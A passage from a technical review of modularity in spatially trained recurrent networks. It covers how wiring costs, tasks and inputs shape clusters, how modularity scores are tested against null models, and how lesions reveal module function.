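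The pressure towards specialised units is weaker within a cluster, however, because connections there are short. With the units only 1 apart, the wiring penalty for the mixed arrangement would fall from 2 to 0.4. A cluster could therefore contain several functions in mixed subspaces even if the network as a whole looked well organised. The pressure also depends on the computation. If a and b both shrank to 0.9 of their value, the mixed arrangement would need no connections between the units, and all three penalties would be the same for both arrangements. Only a penalty on input or output weights could then favour specialised units. The L1 part of BIMT covers these weights, but the seRNN penalty covers only recurrent ones.

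A function that has to combine signals from distant units may also remain in a subspace that spans several clusters, if long connections help the task enough to outweigh the penalty on wiring length. The wiring alone may not be enough to tell which outcome occurred. *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* notes that the same wiring may be compatible with several dynamical solutions.

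No one seems to have published a test of these possibilities in a spatially trained network. None of the networks that Saha and colleagues studied had a spatial penalty. They mention wiring only to say that specialised units would reduce the amount needed, because later circuits could connect to just the units they need. The mixed selectivity of seRNNs suggests that a spatial penalty does not always produce specialised units, but it does not show whether the functions have separate subspaces.

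A direct test would train tanh networks on the same tasks with a wiring cost, with plain L1 and with neither, then compare lesions of whole clusters to lesions of the best subspaces. Tanh networks suit this test better than softplus networks, which already separate Anti and DM1 by unit. If the wiring cost brought the cluster score close to the subspace score, it would have turned directions into groups of units. If cluster lesions still scored near zero while subspace lesions scored well, the functions would be separate but would cross cluster boundaries.

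## Is the clustering more than geometry and sparsity would produce?

The circle of 100 units described earlier, in which each unit links to its two nearest neighbours on either side, has 200 links. Dividing it into ten arcs of ten units severs three links at each cut, so 30 links run between arcs and 170 stay inside them, a share of 0.85. Each arc has a tenth of all link ends, so the share expected by chance is 10 × 0.1² = 0.10, and Q is 0.85 − 0.10 = 0.75.

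The ring's modularity is above the range of 0.3 to 0.7 that Newman and Girvan give as typical of networks with community structure, yet the ring has not been trained and has no inputs or outputs. It also has no natural parts, since moving every cut one unit clockwise gives a different set of arcs with the same score, and there are ten such sets.

Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, explain why. In a ring or grid with only short links, a unit's neighbours tend to be neighbours of each other, and none has links to distant units. For a ring of S units with z neighbours on each side, they estimate the best possible score as 1 − √(2(z + 1)/S). With S = 100 and z = 2, this is 0.755, and dividing the ring into eight arcs would reach it.

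Spatial training pushes a network towards short connections, which can raise its modularity (Q) on their own. A high Q in a trained network may therefore show only that its connections are short.

### What a high score can hide

Sparse networks can have high modularity (Q) even without geometry. Guimerà and colleagues show this for random graphs, in which every pair of units has the same chance of a link. Their approximate formula for the highest Q is (1 − 2/√S)(2/k)^(2/3), where S is the number of units and k is the average number of links per unit. A random graph with 100 units and 200 links has k = 4 and a Q of about 0.50. With k = 10, Q falls to about 0.27. Pruning can therefore raise Q even if the surviving links are randomly placed.

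A random graph can have a high Q even though Q subtracts the share of links expected within groups by chance. That share assumes the grouping was chosen without looking at the links, but an algorithm searches for the best grouping among an enormous number. In a random graph of 200 units with a linking probability of 0.02, a typical group of about 29 units contains 8 links. Guimerà and colleagues calculate that one can usually find seven such groups with about 36 links each. These groups contain about 252 of the 400 links, which gives a Q of about 0.49. A fair test compares a network's Q with the best Q that the same search finds in random networks.

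The search can also miss small modules. Fortunato and Barthélemy's *Resolution limit in community detection* gives the example of a network with 30 groups of five units. Every unit is linked to all the others in its group, and single links join the groups in a ring. The 30 groups are obvious, and treating each as a module gives a Q of 0.876. Merging neighbouring groups in pairs gives 0.888, so an algorithm that maximises Q will report 15 modules.

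Merging two groups raises Q if they have more links between them than d₁d₂/2m, where d₁ and d₂ are their total degrees and m is the number of links in the network. Here each group has a total degree of 22 and m is 330, so the expected number is 22²/660, or about 0.73. Neighbouring groups share one link, so merging them raises Q. As the network grows, the expected number for groups of a given size shrinks, so a single link is enough to merge larger groups. Groups with only a link or two to the outside risk being merged if they have fewer than about √(m/2) internal links. In a network with 200 links, this threshold is 10, the number of links in a fully connected group of five nodes.

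*The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts* (Good, de Montjoye and Clauset, 2009) traces the merging of separate groups to modularity's assumption that a link from one group could end anywhere in the network. If each group spreads the same outside weight evenly over all the other groups, the actual weight between any two groups shrinks along with the expected weight as the number of groups grows, so merging them never raises modularity. Spatially trained networks are probably more like a ring of groups, where merging can raise modularity, because their clusters connect mainly to nearby clusters.

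A common remedy is to multiply the expected share in Q by a resolution parameter, with higher values giving smaller modules. Lancichinetti and Fortunato (2011), in *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection*, show that low values merge small groups and high values split large ones. If group sizes vary widely, no single value avoids both errors, even when other methods find the groups easily. *Community detection in graphs* notes that real networks usually contain groups of very different sizes.

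Many different groupings may also have almost the same score. Good and colleagues find that when k groups have similar total degree, merging two of them lowers Q by at most 2/k², which is 0.005 for 20 groups. If the groups form a connected network, they can be merged in at least 2^(k−1) ways, or more than 500,000 for 20 groups, and many of these have nearly the same score. In three metabolic networks, high-scoring groupings differed even in which members the largest modules contained.

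This matters for lesion tests, because researchers usually silence whichever clusters the algorithm returned. Good and colleagues suggest combining information from many high-scoring groupings. For a trained network, one could repeat the search and lesion only the groups that keep recurring. They also show that the maximum Q depends on both the size of the network and the number of modules, so a 400-unit network can have a higher Q than a 100-unit network without having clearer modules.

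### Normalised cut

Normalised cut is an alternative measure that avoids the comparison with chance. For each group, it divides the total weight of the connections that leave the group by the total weight of all connection ends in the group, then adds up the results:

Ncut = Σᵢ cutᵢ / volᵢ.

A lower Ncut means better separation. In the ring, each arc has 40 link ends, 6 of which belong to links that leave it, so each arc contributes 0.15 and the ten arcs give an Ncut of 1.5. When g groups have equal total degrees, Q = 1 − 1/g − Ncut/g, which gives 0.75 for the ring as before. Among divisions into the same number of such groups, a lower Ncut therefore always means a higher Q.

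A group's contribution to normalised cut depends only on its own connections, however large the rest of the network is. But the total usually falls when groups merge, and it reaches zero when one group contains everything, so the researcher has to fix the number of groups beforehand. The ring also scores well, so normalised cut, like Q, needs a comparison network.

### A ladder of null models

A null model keeps some properties of a network and randomises the rest. If the real network has a higher Q than its randomised versions, the properties they share cannot fully explain its clustering. Each row of the table describes a null model that keeps a different property, and the last column gives the best Q found in randomised versions of the ring. The best Q for the ring itself is 0.755.

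| Null model | What it keeps | What a higher Q than the null rules out | Ring's null |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same density | Number of units and links | Sparsity as the whole cause | About 0.5 |
| Same degrees | Each unit's number of links | Sparsity and uneven degrees | About 0.5 |
| Weights shuffled | Which pairs have links, and the set of weights | The layout of links and a few very strong weights | 0.755 |
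| Same relation to distance | How weight depends on length | Geometry as the whole cause | 0.755 |

The ring easily beats the nulls that keep only density or degrees. A researcher who stopped there would conclude that it has significant modules.

Keeping each unit's degree fixed in the random graphs matters more when the network has hubs, units with far more links than the rest. *Partitioning and modularity of graphs with arbitrary degree distribution* finds that the highest Q of a random graph is roughly proportional to the average of the square roots of the degrees, divided by the average degree. Quadrupling every unit's links therefore roughly halves Q, and distributing the same number of links less evenly also lowers it.

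Shuffling the weights is more relevant to trained networks, where most pairs of units may be connected and the connections differ in strength. Suppose nearly all the weight in a network of 100 units lies in 25 connections between random pairs. These form small separate fragments, and treating each one as a module gives a weighted Q of nearly 0.9. A few strong weights can therefore produce a high Q wherever they are. This matters for the seRNNs of Sheeran and colleagues, because the more modular networks also had lower weight entropy. Shuffling their weights would show how much of the higher Q comes from concentrating the weight and how much from where the strong connections are.

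Shuffling weights only among pairs that are equally far apart preserves the relation between weight and distance. Every weight stays on a connection of the same length, so the wiring cost does not change. In the ring, all pairs one or two steps apart are linked and no others are. Shuffling within each distance therefore leaves every link in place, so geometry completely explains the ring's score.

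### Taking distance out of Q

Distance can also enter the definition of Q. Expert, Evans and colleagues (2010), in *Uncovering space-independent communities in spatial networks*, replace the weight expected from degrees alone with

Pᵢⱼ = NᵢNⱼ f(dᵢⱼ),

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between i and j, and N measures the importance of a node, such as its degree or the population of a town. They estimate f from the network itself, dividing the total weight at distance d by the total of NᵢNⱼ over all pairs at that distance. The spatial version of Q is then

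Q_spa = (1/2m) Σᵢⱼ (Aᵢⱼ − Pᵢⱼ) δ(gᵢ, gⱼ).

Q_spa is higher when members of a group have stronger connections than other pairs the same distance apart. In the ring, the expected weight equals the actual weight for every pair, so Q_spa is zero for every grouping.

A real boundary can still be detected after correcting for distance. For example, four units sit in a row, A1, A2, B1 and B2, with one link between the two As and one between the two Bs. Dividing the As from the Bs gives an ordinary Q of 0.5. Two of the three adjacent pairs have links, so the expected weight between any two adjacent units is 2/3. The spatial Q is still positive, at 0.33, because distance explains why the links are short but not why A2 and B1 have no link.

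Expert and colleagues tested the method on six months of mobile phone calls between 571 Belgian communes. Ordinary Q gave 18 geographically compact modules. Spatial Q gave two large ones, covering about three quarters of the communes, that closely followed the division between Dutch and French speakers. It put Brussels with the French-speaking group, although the city lies within Flanders.

They also generated 100 random networks that kept each commune's number of customers and the relation between calls and distance. Ordinary Q averaged 0.706 in these networks and was 0.796 in the real one, so distance and population alone reproduced most of the score. The difference of 0.09 was 55 standard deviations because the random networks varied so little. A null model can therefore be rejected with a tiny p-value and still explain most of the clustering. Spatial Q averaged 0.005 in the random networks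 and was 0.088 in the real one.

One can choose a curve for f in advance instead of estimating it. *Null Models for Community Detection in Spatially-Embedded, Temporal Networks* (2014) describes work that used an exponential decay with distance, but favors models that draw on the data because the choice of curve is arbitrary. In a trained network, estimating f also avoids the need to know beforehand how the penalty affects each length.

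### Whether wiring economy explains the modules of brains

Neuroscientists have compared brain networks with several of these null models. *Mesoscopic Organization Reveals the Constraints Governing Caenorhabditis elegans Nervous System* (Pan, Chatterjee and Sinha, 2010) analysed the worm's 279 connected neurons outside the pharynx. It found six modules and a Q of 0.491 in the network of chemical synapses and direct electrical contacts, compared with an average Q of 0.258 in random networks with the same degrees.

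That null does not preserve distances, so Pan and colleagues examined geometry separately. Neurons in the same module often lay close together, but seven of the 15 pairs of modules were not significantly separated along the body. Treating the worm's ganglia, which are groups of neighbouring neurons, as modules gave a Q of only 0.203. The best modules are therefore not simply spatial clusters, although a null network that preserved the relation between connection and distance would have tested this more directly. Shared ancestry between cells did not explain the modules either.

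Samu, Seth and Nowotny (2014), in *Influence of Wiring Cost on the Large-Scale Architecture of Human Cortical Connectivity*, used a map of the human cortex with 998 regions and 17,865 connections, based on brain scans of five people. They made three kinds of randomised network with the same degrees as the cortex. The first had no spatial constraint, and the second kept each region's total connection length. For the third, they accepted only rewirings that shortened the connections.

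| Network | Average connection length | Clustering coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Cortex | 28 mm | 0.27 |
| Same degrees | 76 mm | 0.02 |
| Same degrees and wiring length | 28 mm | 0.17 |
| Same degrees, shorter wiring | 19 mm | 0.29 |

Wiring length accounted for much of the cortex's local clustering, most of its hierarchy and most of the dense connections among its hubs. But the 998-region network was significantly more modular than the randomised networks. The test was demanding because the randomised networks that kept wiring length shared about half of their connections with the cortex, and those with shorter wiring shared about two thirds. Any modular structure in these shared connections would also have raised the modularity of the randomised networks.

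In *Constraints and spandrels of interareal connectomes*, Rubinov (2016) tested whether wiring cost reproduces the modules of the mouse brain (112 areas) and the fly brain (49 areas). He compared groupings with normalised mutual information, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are maximally different. Networks that put the strongest weights on the shortest pathways scored 0.68 for the mouse and 0.62 for the fly, but their wiring cost was unrealistically low. Networks that matched the real wiring cost of each area but were otherwise random scored 0.43 and 0.48. A benchmark with the real modules built in scored 0.84 for both.

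A realistic wiring cost is therefore not enough to produce these modules. This does not fully rule out geometry as the explanation, because two networks can have the same total cost but a different mix of short and long connections. A stricter test preserves the full relation between connection weight and distance.

Rubinov then fixed the weight inside each module and the total weight of each area's connections. Larger modules containing smaller ones appeared, as did rich clubs, which are groups of densely interconnected hubs. He had not built in either feature, and he calls these by-products spandrels, after the roughly triangular spaces between arches and the rectangular frame around them. The modules themselves are among the model's assumptions, so they are not by-products in this model.

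In *The modular organization of human anatomical brain networks*, Betzel, Medaglia and colleagues (2017) looked for modules only among connections that a rule for reducing wiring cost does not predict. These modules differed from those found by the standard method. Controlling for wiring cost can therefore change which brain regions are grouped together, as well as the modularity score.

None of these studies supports the idea that wiring economy fully explains the modules in brains, which have many long connections that a purely economical design would lack. This conclusion does not carry over to trained networks, because the researcher chooses how strong the wiring penalty is. With a strong enough penalty, geometry might explain nearly all of the clustering.

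### The nulls that trained networks have faced

Most studies of spatially trained networks compare them with other trained networks instead of randomised ones. Achterberg and colleagues compared seRNNs with L1 networks and showed that the spatial penalty raises Q, but we would expect the same result if the penalty only shortened connections without organising functions. Sheeran and colleagues separated the effects of distance and communicability, but this does not rule out that explanation. Neither study appears to compare Q with that of a randomised network that keeps the trained relation between weight and distance.

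The small-world index compares a network with random networks that ignore distance, so local wiring raises both the index and modularity (Q). Rubinov warns that reporting two features together can be circular analysis if one implies the other. Reporting that a spatial network is both modular and small-world may therefore count the same short connections twice.

In *Growing Brains*, the trained network was more clustered than versions with its units' positions shuffled. This shows that the units are spatially ordered, but not that there are boundaries between groups. If the units' preferences changed gradually across the grid, grouping them by task profile would still produce compact patches that were more clustered than the shuffles, but the patches' edges would be arbitrary. A stricter test would use a null model that preserves how similarity falls with distance, then check whether similarity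 in the trained network drops more sharply at the edges of patches than the null model predicts.

For other methods, the training setup already provides some of the controls. Rewiring algorithms fix the number of connections, so networks trained with and without a wiring cost have the same density. Khona and colleagues use a mask to fix which connections are permitted. An untrained network with the same mask already has much of the clustering that short connections produce, so the useful comparison is Q before and after training. They used random masks to compare accuracy. *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* already rearranges trained weights to score wiring cost, and much the same procedure could be used to compute Q for random rearrangements.

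Clune and colleagues used a control task without separate parts, which allows a comparison that the ladder doesn't include. The connection cost raised Q less on this task than on the two-sided one, and this difference is better evidence that the task affects Q than either increase is alone.

The distance-matched test would take little compute for an seRNN. Its units lie on a regular grid, so many pairs are exactly the same distance apart. The test would shuffle the weights among pairs at the same distance, search for the best grouping, and repeat this perhaps a thousand times. If training leaves most units with almost no connections, as in *Growing Brains*, the shuffle would spread the weights over all of them, and the shuffled networks would use more units than the trained one. Restricting the shuffle to active units, or keeping each unit's total weight, would prevent this.

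### A module that geometry predicts may still have a function

A null model tests whether certain properties are enough to explain the clustering. It does not test what the clusters do, and a cluster may have a function even if it began as a by-product. Rubinov makes this point about by-products, and suggests that the default-mode network, which has a role in human self-reflection and memory, began as a by-product of modules and hubs and later came to serve higher cognition. His hypothesis is about a rich club, a group of densely interconnected hubs, but the same reasoning applies to a module.

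Clustering can also change the activity of an untrained network. Liang, Wang and Zhou (2020), in *Less is More*, simulated 50,000 spiking neurons in 100 separate squares and replaced links between squares with links inside them. Wiring cost and firing rates fell, while responses to weak stimuli became much stronger. But all 100 clusters had the same design and the network had no task, so the result does not show that different clusters do different jobs.

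In a trained network, a distance-matched null may also remove some of the evidence for function. If training brings units that work together close to each other, their strong connections become short, and the estimate of f(d) includes them. In the row of four units, the correction lowered Q from 0.5 to 0.33 even though the two pairs were completely separate. A low spatial Q is therefore weaker evidence against functional modules than a high one is against a purely geometric explanation. A high spatial Q would not establish function either, because the unexplained structure could come from other sources, such as where the designer placed the inputs.

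The ring could acquire functions without changing any of its links. Suppose a designer sends ten separate signals into the ring, one into each arc, and reads each answer from the arc that received the signal. Silencing an arc would mainly harm its own answer, but Q would still be 0.75 and the distance-matched null would still reproduce it exactly. Moving the cuts by five units would give the same Q, but each new arc would contain half of one working part and half of the next.

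## Does the wiring cost or the task give a module its function?

In the ring, the designer gave each arc its function by choosing where the signals enter. In most spatially trained networks, nobody assigns functions to clusters, so if a cluster ends up with one, either the task loss or the wiring cost could have produced it.

### Three explanations

The wiring cost may create functional modules by separating functions that a network would otherwise mix, because mixing them requires connections between distant units, which the cost penalizes.

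Alternatively, the task alone may divide the network into functional groups, and the wiring cost may only gather the members of each group in space. Driscoll and colleagues found such groups in softplus networks that had no wiring cost.

The cost may also create clusters that the task ignores, with every function spread over several of them.

All three explanations are compatible with a trained network that has clear clusters. They differ in what should happen when a researcher changes only the wiring cost or only the task.

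| Explanation | Raise the cost, keep the task | Change the task, keep the cost |
|---|---|---|
| The cost creates functional modules | Mixed functions become separable | Clusters divide up the new work |
| The cost places a division made by the task | The same functional groups move closer together | New functional groups form, and clusters follow them |
| The task ignores the clusters | Clusters sharpen, but functions stay spread out | Similar clusters form and cut across the new functions |

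Structural modularity should rise with the wiring cost in all three cases, so Q cannot distinguish them. Measures of whether neighbouring units respond alike have a similar problem, because they rise whether the cost creates functional groups or only places the members of existing groups near each other. The useful comparison is between functional groups identified without using the units' positions.

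Different networks may also fit different explanations. In the retina experiments of Clune and colleagues, a connection cost produced separate detectors for the two sides in some runs, which fits the first row. The connection cost also raised Q on a task without separate parts, which fits the last row.

### Changing the goal during evolution

Kashtan and Alon (2005), in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, varied the task without any cost on the length of connections. They evolved logic circuits towards goals such as

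(X XOR Y) AND (Z XOR W),

where X XOR Y is true if exactly one of X and Y is true. A circuit could compute the two XORs in separate parts and then combine them, but evolution towards this fixed goal usually produced circuits without clear modules. Modular circuits evolved when the goal kept switching between this formula and the same formula with OR in place of AND.

Both goals need the same two XORs and differ only in the last step. A circuit with a separate part for each XOR can therefore adapt to a switch between goals with a few changes, while one without separate parts may need many. Kashtan and Alon call such goals modularly varying. They found the same effect in small neural networks that had to recognise objects on the left and right of a retina, a task that Clune and colleagues later adapted. When the goal stopped changing, modularity declined.

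A task can therefore produce modules without a wiring cost. But the fixed goal contained the same two sub-problems as the changing one, so separable parts were not enough. The modules depended on a history of goals that reused those parts. Spatially embedded networks usually train on a fixed task or a fixed set of tasks, and gradient descent does not select networks for how quickly they could adapt to a new goal, so they may rarely become modular in this way.

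### Separating activity without positions

In *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization*, Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti add a pressure to separate functions that has nothing to do with distance. They divide a recurrent network's units into two equal groups in advance and minimise

task loss + λ₁ · ½Σw² + λ₂ · I(X; Y),

where X and Y are the activities of the two groups. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the amount by which knowing one group's activity reduces uncertainty about the other's, and it is zero if the two are independent. A second network estimates it by learning to distinguish real pairs of activity patterns from shuffled pairs. The units have no positions, the penalty on squared weights treats connections within and between groups alike, and the loss does not specify which group should do which job.

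One of Tomoda and colleagues' tasks is to store two independent bits, each switched on and off by its own inputs. They trained 20 networks with the information term and 20 without it. All 40 learned the task, and errors did not differ significantly between the two conditions. To measure specialisation, they compared how strongly each group's activity correlated with the two outputs, on a scale from 0 (no difference between the groups) to 1. The average was 0.62 with the information term and 0.07 without it. In the network they show that was trained without the term, most units responded to both bits.

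Two independent sub-tasks therefore did not divide the network by themselves. This is evidence against the idea that the task always creates the division, but the networks used tanh units, which also formed few clusters in Yang and colleagues' work. The networks could still have represented the two bits in separate subspaces.

Tomoda and colleagues also tracked the two kinds of modularity over training. Functional modularity, based on correlations in activity, rose within the first 300 steps, while structural modularity rose more slowly. They found this order in the 10 networks that became structurally modular on the memory task, and again in the average over all 20 runs when gated recurrent networks had to separate a mixture of two chaotic signals. They conclude that functional specialisation comes first and probably drives the structural change.

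The order is clear, but it does not establish the cause. A network's activity depends on its weights and inputs, so its response to given inputs cannot change before some of the weights do. The measure that lags, Q, summarizes only the absolute values of the recurrent weights. It therefore misses changes in sign and changes in the input weights, either of which could separate the groups' activity early. The loss also rewards independent activity directly and modular wiring only indirectly.

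The other 10 memory networks had structural scores below 0.1. In the example Tomoda and colleagues show, one group handled both bits, while the other had lost most of its connections and carried mainly noise. This solution satisfies the information term because noise in one group carries no information about the other. Pressure for independence can therefore leave a group without any function.

When they removed the penalty on squared weights in the chaotic-signal task, functional modularity stayed at about 0.38, but structural modularity fell from 0.088 to 0.013. The information term therefore created the functional division, and the weight penalty made the wiring reflect it, as the second explanation would predict for a wiring cost. However, the penalty ignored distance, and its effect was small compared with the structural score of 0.5 that two equal groups can reach.

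### Modules that come from the inputs

Groups of units with similar activity need not come from either the wiring cost or the task. In *Modular boundaries in recurrent neural networks*, Tanner, Mansour L. and colleagues (2024) look for modules in correlated activity instead of wiring. In the first version of the paper, from 2023, they reported that such modules exist before training and traced them to asymmetries in the sign and strength of the connections from the input units.

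The mechanism is easiest to follow in a feedforward network with random weights. Two input units send independent random signals to 100 output units. If we ignore nonlinearity, the correlation between two output units is the cosine of the angle between their pairs of incoming weights. A unit with weights (1, 1) has a correlation of 0.95 with a unit with weights (1, 0.5), 0 with one with weights (1, −1), and −1 with one with weights (−1, −1). Tanner and colleagues found that the modules matched the four possible combinations of signs. Because the network was untrained, its modules could not reflect a task.

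The revised version makes the weaker claim that input weights only partly explain the modules in recurrent networks, and that the sign rule does not directly give the right boundaries. Similarity between units' recurrent weights does not predict well how correlated their activity is. The Jacobian predicts this better. This matrix records how a small change in each unit's activity would affect every other unit. Over 50 networks, the similarity of units' rows in the Jacobian had an average correlation with the similarity of their activity of 0.40 in a perceptual decision task and 0.27 in a task that required responding to one signal but not another. The Jacobian depends on the current activity as well as the weights, so these modules reflect what the network is doing at the time.

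Another result supports this reading. Tanner and colleagues trained one network on both tasks and could tell from how its units grouped which task it was performing. The weights were the same for both tasks, so the wiring alone did not determine the groups.

They also tested whether the modules affect the output. In the decision task, the network reports which of two stimuli comes from the distribution with the higher average. One module's activity rose with the accumulated difference between the stimuli, and another's fell. Cutting the first module's connections to the output units reduced accuracy to nearly 0% when stimulus 1 was correct and left the other trials unaffected. Cutting the second module's connections reduced accuracy to nearly 0% only when stimulus 2 was correct.

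A network that guessed would be right half the time, so accuracy near zero means that the lesioned network consistently gave the wrong answer. The two modules seem to push a single comparison in opposite directions, so a lesion biases the network towards one answer rather than removing one of two functions, even though the results look like a double dissociation.

### Geometry first, task later

*Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology*, an August 2026 preprint by Beyh, Kim and colleagues, comes closer to changing a spatial constraint while keeping the task the same. Its working-memory networks, described earlier, have 100 units, each assigned to a region of the left cortex. Beyh and colleagues trained 100 networks in each of the three classes.

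| Class | Spatial constraint | Average accuracy | Average epochs until performance was stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | None | 92% | 4,019 |
| Masked | Inputs and outputs restricted to certain regions | 74% | 21,150 |
| Biophysical | The same restriction, plus cortical geometry | 76% | 11,729 |

The last class has the penalty

λ(1 − r + Σw²/n),

where r is the correlation between the recurrent weights and the closeness of the regions they connect, and n is the number of units. The other two classes have only the squared-weight term. Adding geometry to the masked networks cut their training time by almost half and hardly changed their accuracy. Networks without either constraint learned fastest and best.

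Beyh and colleagues then tested how well the networks predict human brain activity. They took the five directions in which a network's activity varied most and measured how much of the variation in brain scans from 100 people, who were performing a different working-memory task, lay along them. The biophysical networks' directions scored on average 5.5 standard deviations above random sets of five directions, while those of the other two classes scored no better than random.

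Any smooth spatial pattern might predict brain activity to some extent, because nearby brain regions tend to behave alike. To test this, Beyh and colleagues rotated the cortical map. Neighbouring units mostly stayed neighbours, but the geometry no longer matched the regions the units represented. They retrained five networks on each of 200 rotated maps. These networks averaged 3.4 standard deviations above chance, so smoothness accounts for part of the result. None of the rotated maps did as well as the real one, which means the actual arrangement of the cortex also matters.

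This null model is stricter than most in the field, but it tests how well the network predicts brain activity, not what its modules do. Beyh and colleagues did not silence any clusters or test whether a group of units does a distinct part of the task. A network could match brain scans well and still spread every step of its computation over all its clusters.

The changes during training bear more directly on the three explanations. The biophysical networks' weights quickly came to resemble cortical geometry while accuracy was still 0%. Their predictions of brain activity improved next, mostly before accuracy did. As the networks learned the task, their resemblance to the geometry fell to an intermediate level. The cosine similarity therefore passed through about 0.25 twice, once as it rose and once as it fell. Predictions of brain activity were 1.5 standard deviations above the random baseline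 the first time and 6.3 the second.

Tomoda and colleagues saw the opposite order, with function appearing before structure, but each study's loss function helps explain its result. The biophysical networks start with recurrent weights between −0.01 and 0.01. A correlation does not depend on the overall size of the weights, so tiny changes can raise r long before the weights are strong enough to solve the task. In Tomoda and colleagues' networks, the information term acts on activity, so activity separates first. Neither order is likely to be a general rule of learning.

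The biophysical networks lost some of their spatial order, which is more informative. At first their wiring was spatially ordered but they could not do the task, so spatial order can form without any function. Later, their strongest connections became longer on average, and both local clustering and links between modules increased. The task therefore changed the early spatial pattern, whereas the third explanation might suggest that it would simply leave the pattern alone. We do not know whether the resulting clusters had separate functions.

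Beyh and colleagues also fed the trained networks noise instead of task inputs. Most of the networks' ability to predict brain activity came from patterns common to both conditions, and a smaller part came from patterns specific to the task inputs. Beyh and colleagues attribute the common part to the embedded geometry. However, the weights had already been trained on the task, so using noise inputs does not remove the task's influence.

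### Measured brains and evolved reservoirs

*Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (2026) varies the form of the wiring cost. Its networks have 312 units, whose positions come from either neurons in a mouse's visual cortex or an artificial grid. The study compares 11 combinations of starting weights, positions and penalties on three decision tasks, with 20 runs of each. The table shows three of the combinations that use real positions, and their accuracy on a task that requires choosing the option that leads towards a goal.

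| Starting weights | Treatment of communicability | Q | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| From recorded brain activity | Multiplied by weight and length | 0.4–0.5 | 92% |
| From recorded brain activity | Matched to cortical data | Much lower | 98.5% |
| Random | Multiplied by weight and length | 0.4–0.5 | 63% |

When the starting weights came from brain activity, the treatment of communicability changed modularity a lot but accuracy little. With random starting weights, the networks became just as modular but reached only 63% on this task, the same as a plain recurrent network. Modularity was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance.

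The paper interprets a Q of 0.4 to 0.5 as a sign of distinct functional subnetworks, but Q cannot show that such subnetworks exist. The accuracy of the whole network cannot rule them out, since a weakly modular network may still have separable functions.

The starting weights reflect which neurons in the brain were active together, but shuffling them among pairs of units did not significantly change performance. The benefit therefore seems to come from the statistics of the weights, not from functional groups carried over from the brain. However, drawing new weights from the same distribution made performance worse, which complicates this conclusion.

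In *Cortically-Embedded RNNs for integration of cortex-wide neuroscience data*, Sevenster, Thrivikraman and colleagues (2025) place units at the positions of macaque or human cortical areas. Inputs enter only at primary sensory areas, and an area that controls eye movements produces the responses. Single networks learned up to 26 tasks. The best models were trained with penalties on both long connections and departures from the density of dendritic spines, where neurons receive most of their excitatory inputs.

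Connection strength fell exponentially with distance, as it does in brains, only when the distance penalty used squared weights. An absolute-weight penalty can remove a long connection completely, as in the earlier example of a weight that the task pulls towards 0.5. With a squared penalty, λdw², the same example gives a weight of 0.5/(1 + 2λd), which shrinks gradually as distance grows but never reaches zero. The form of the penalty therefore affects how sharply clusters separate, even when the task stays the same. Sevenster and colleagues judged their networks by task performance, connectivity and activity patterns, and did not test what individual modules do.

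*Evolutionary Optimization Reveals Structural Constraints on Reservoir Architecture for Spatiotemporal Chaos* (Dehghani, 2026) studies reservoirs, recurrent networks with fixed random weights and a trained output layer. An evolutionary algorithm tuned five settings, including the number of units and the number of connections per unit, to predict a chaotic system accurately. The algorithm did not select for low connection cost, but the average cost still fell from about 68 to 29. Modularity stayed within a narrow band around 0.44, which Dehghani interprets as an intermediate balance between separation and integration.

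That value comes from a rescaled axis, on which 0 is the lowest Q in the population and 1 is the highest. The original scores ran from −0.028 to 0.036, so a Q of zero becomes 0.028/0.064, or about 0.44. The band therefore marks the absence of modules, not moderate modularity. This is expected, because the algorithm could change only the overall settings and not individual connections, which left the weights random. The result shows that lower connection cost need not produce modules, but it is weak evidence about networks whose training can shape each connection.

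### How the explanations fare

The best evidence that a cost can create functional modules still comes from networks evolved under a connection cost, although that cost did not need to depend on distance. None of the studies of gradient-trained recurrent networks described here shows that a wiring cost separated functions that would have stayed mixed in networks trained on the same task without it.

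The idea that the wiring cost only places an existing division in space fits networks that form functional groups anyway, such as those with softplus units. It also fits Tomoda and colleagues' finding that a weight penalty strengthened structural modularity without changing functional modularity. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because activity in their two-bit task stayed mixed when nothing else separated the groups. The task and the type of network must produce a division before the cost can place it in space. Separable inputs and scarce resources, the conditions Béna and Goodman identified, make such a division more likely.

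The evidence for clusters without functions is strongest early in training, when the biophysical networks had developed spatial structure but could not yet perform the task. In the mouse-based networks, changing the form of the wiring cost could also change Q greatly with little effect on performance. Neither result shows that the final clusters play no role in the task, because neither study tested their functions.

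Tanner and colleagues found that input connections can produce correlated groups without training, which complicates all three explanations. Studies that fix where signals enter, such as those by Beyh and colleagues and by Sevenster and colleagues, should therefore also test whether the functions move when the inputs are moved.

To test this directly, researchers could train networks from the same starting weights on two tasks, one with separable parts and one without, at several strengths of the wiring cost. They could then group units by what they contribute to each task, ignoring their positions, and compare the groups across conditions. If the groups in the separable task were the same at every strength, the cost would have affected only their positions. If they appeared only once the cost was high enough, the cost would have helped create them.

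## What lesions can show about a module's function

To group units by what they contribute to a task, researchers need to measure that contribution. Activity provides only correlational evidence, so they usually use lesions.

### From selectivity to necessity

A recording can show that a module is selective, whereas a lesion tests whether it is necessary, meaning that the network cannot do the task without it. A selective module may be unnecessary because it holds a copy of a signal and the output never uses that copy. A module may also be necessary for every task without being selective for any of them, if its constant activity keeps its neighbours in their working range.

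Suppose a recurrent network has learned to remember one of eight positions through a delay, and to report which of two signals is stronger. It has two modules of 30 units, A and B. A researcher silences each module in turn, then each of 100 random groups of 30 units. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Units silenced | Memory accuracy | Comparison accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 95% |
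| Module A | 55% | 92% |
| Module B | 91% | 60% |
| Random groups, average | 88% | 89% |
| Random groups, lowest | 80% | 82% |

Removing module A lowers accuracy by 40 points on memory and 3 on comparison, while removing module B lowers it by 4 points on memory and 35 on comparison. This is a double dissociation, and the index Saha and colleagues use would be 0.35 − 0.04 = 0.31. Raw points are not quite comparable between the tasks, because chance accuracy is 12.5% on memory and 50% on comparison. Removing module A eliminates about half of the network's above-chance accuracy on memory, and removing module B eliminates more than three quarters of it on comparison.

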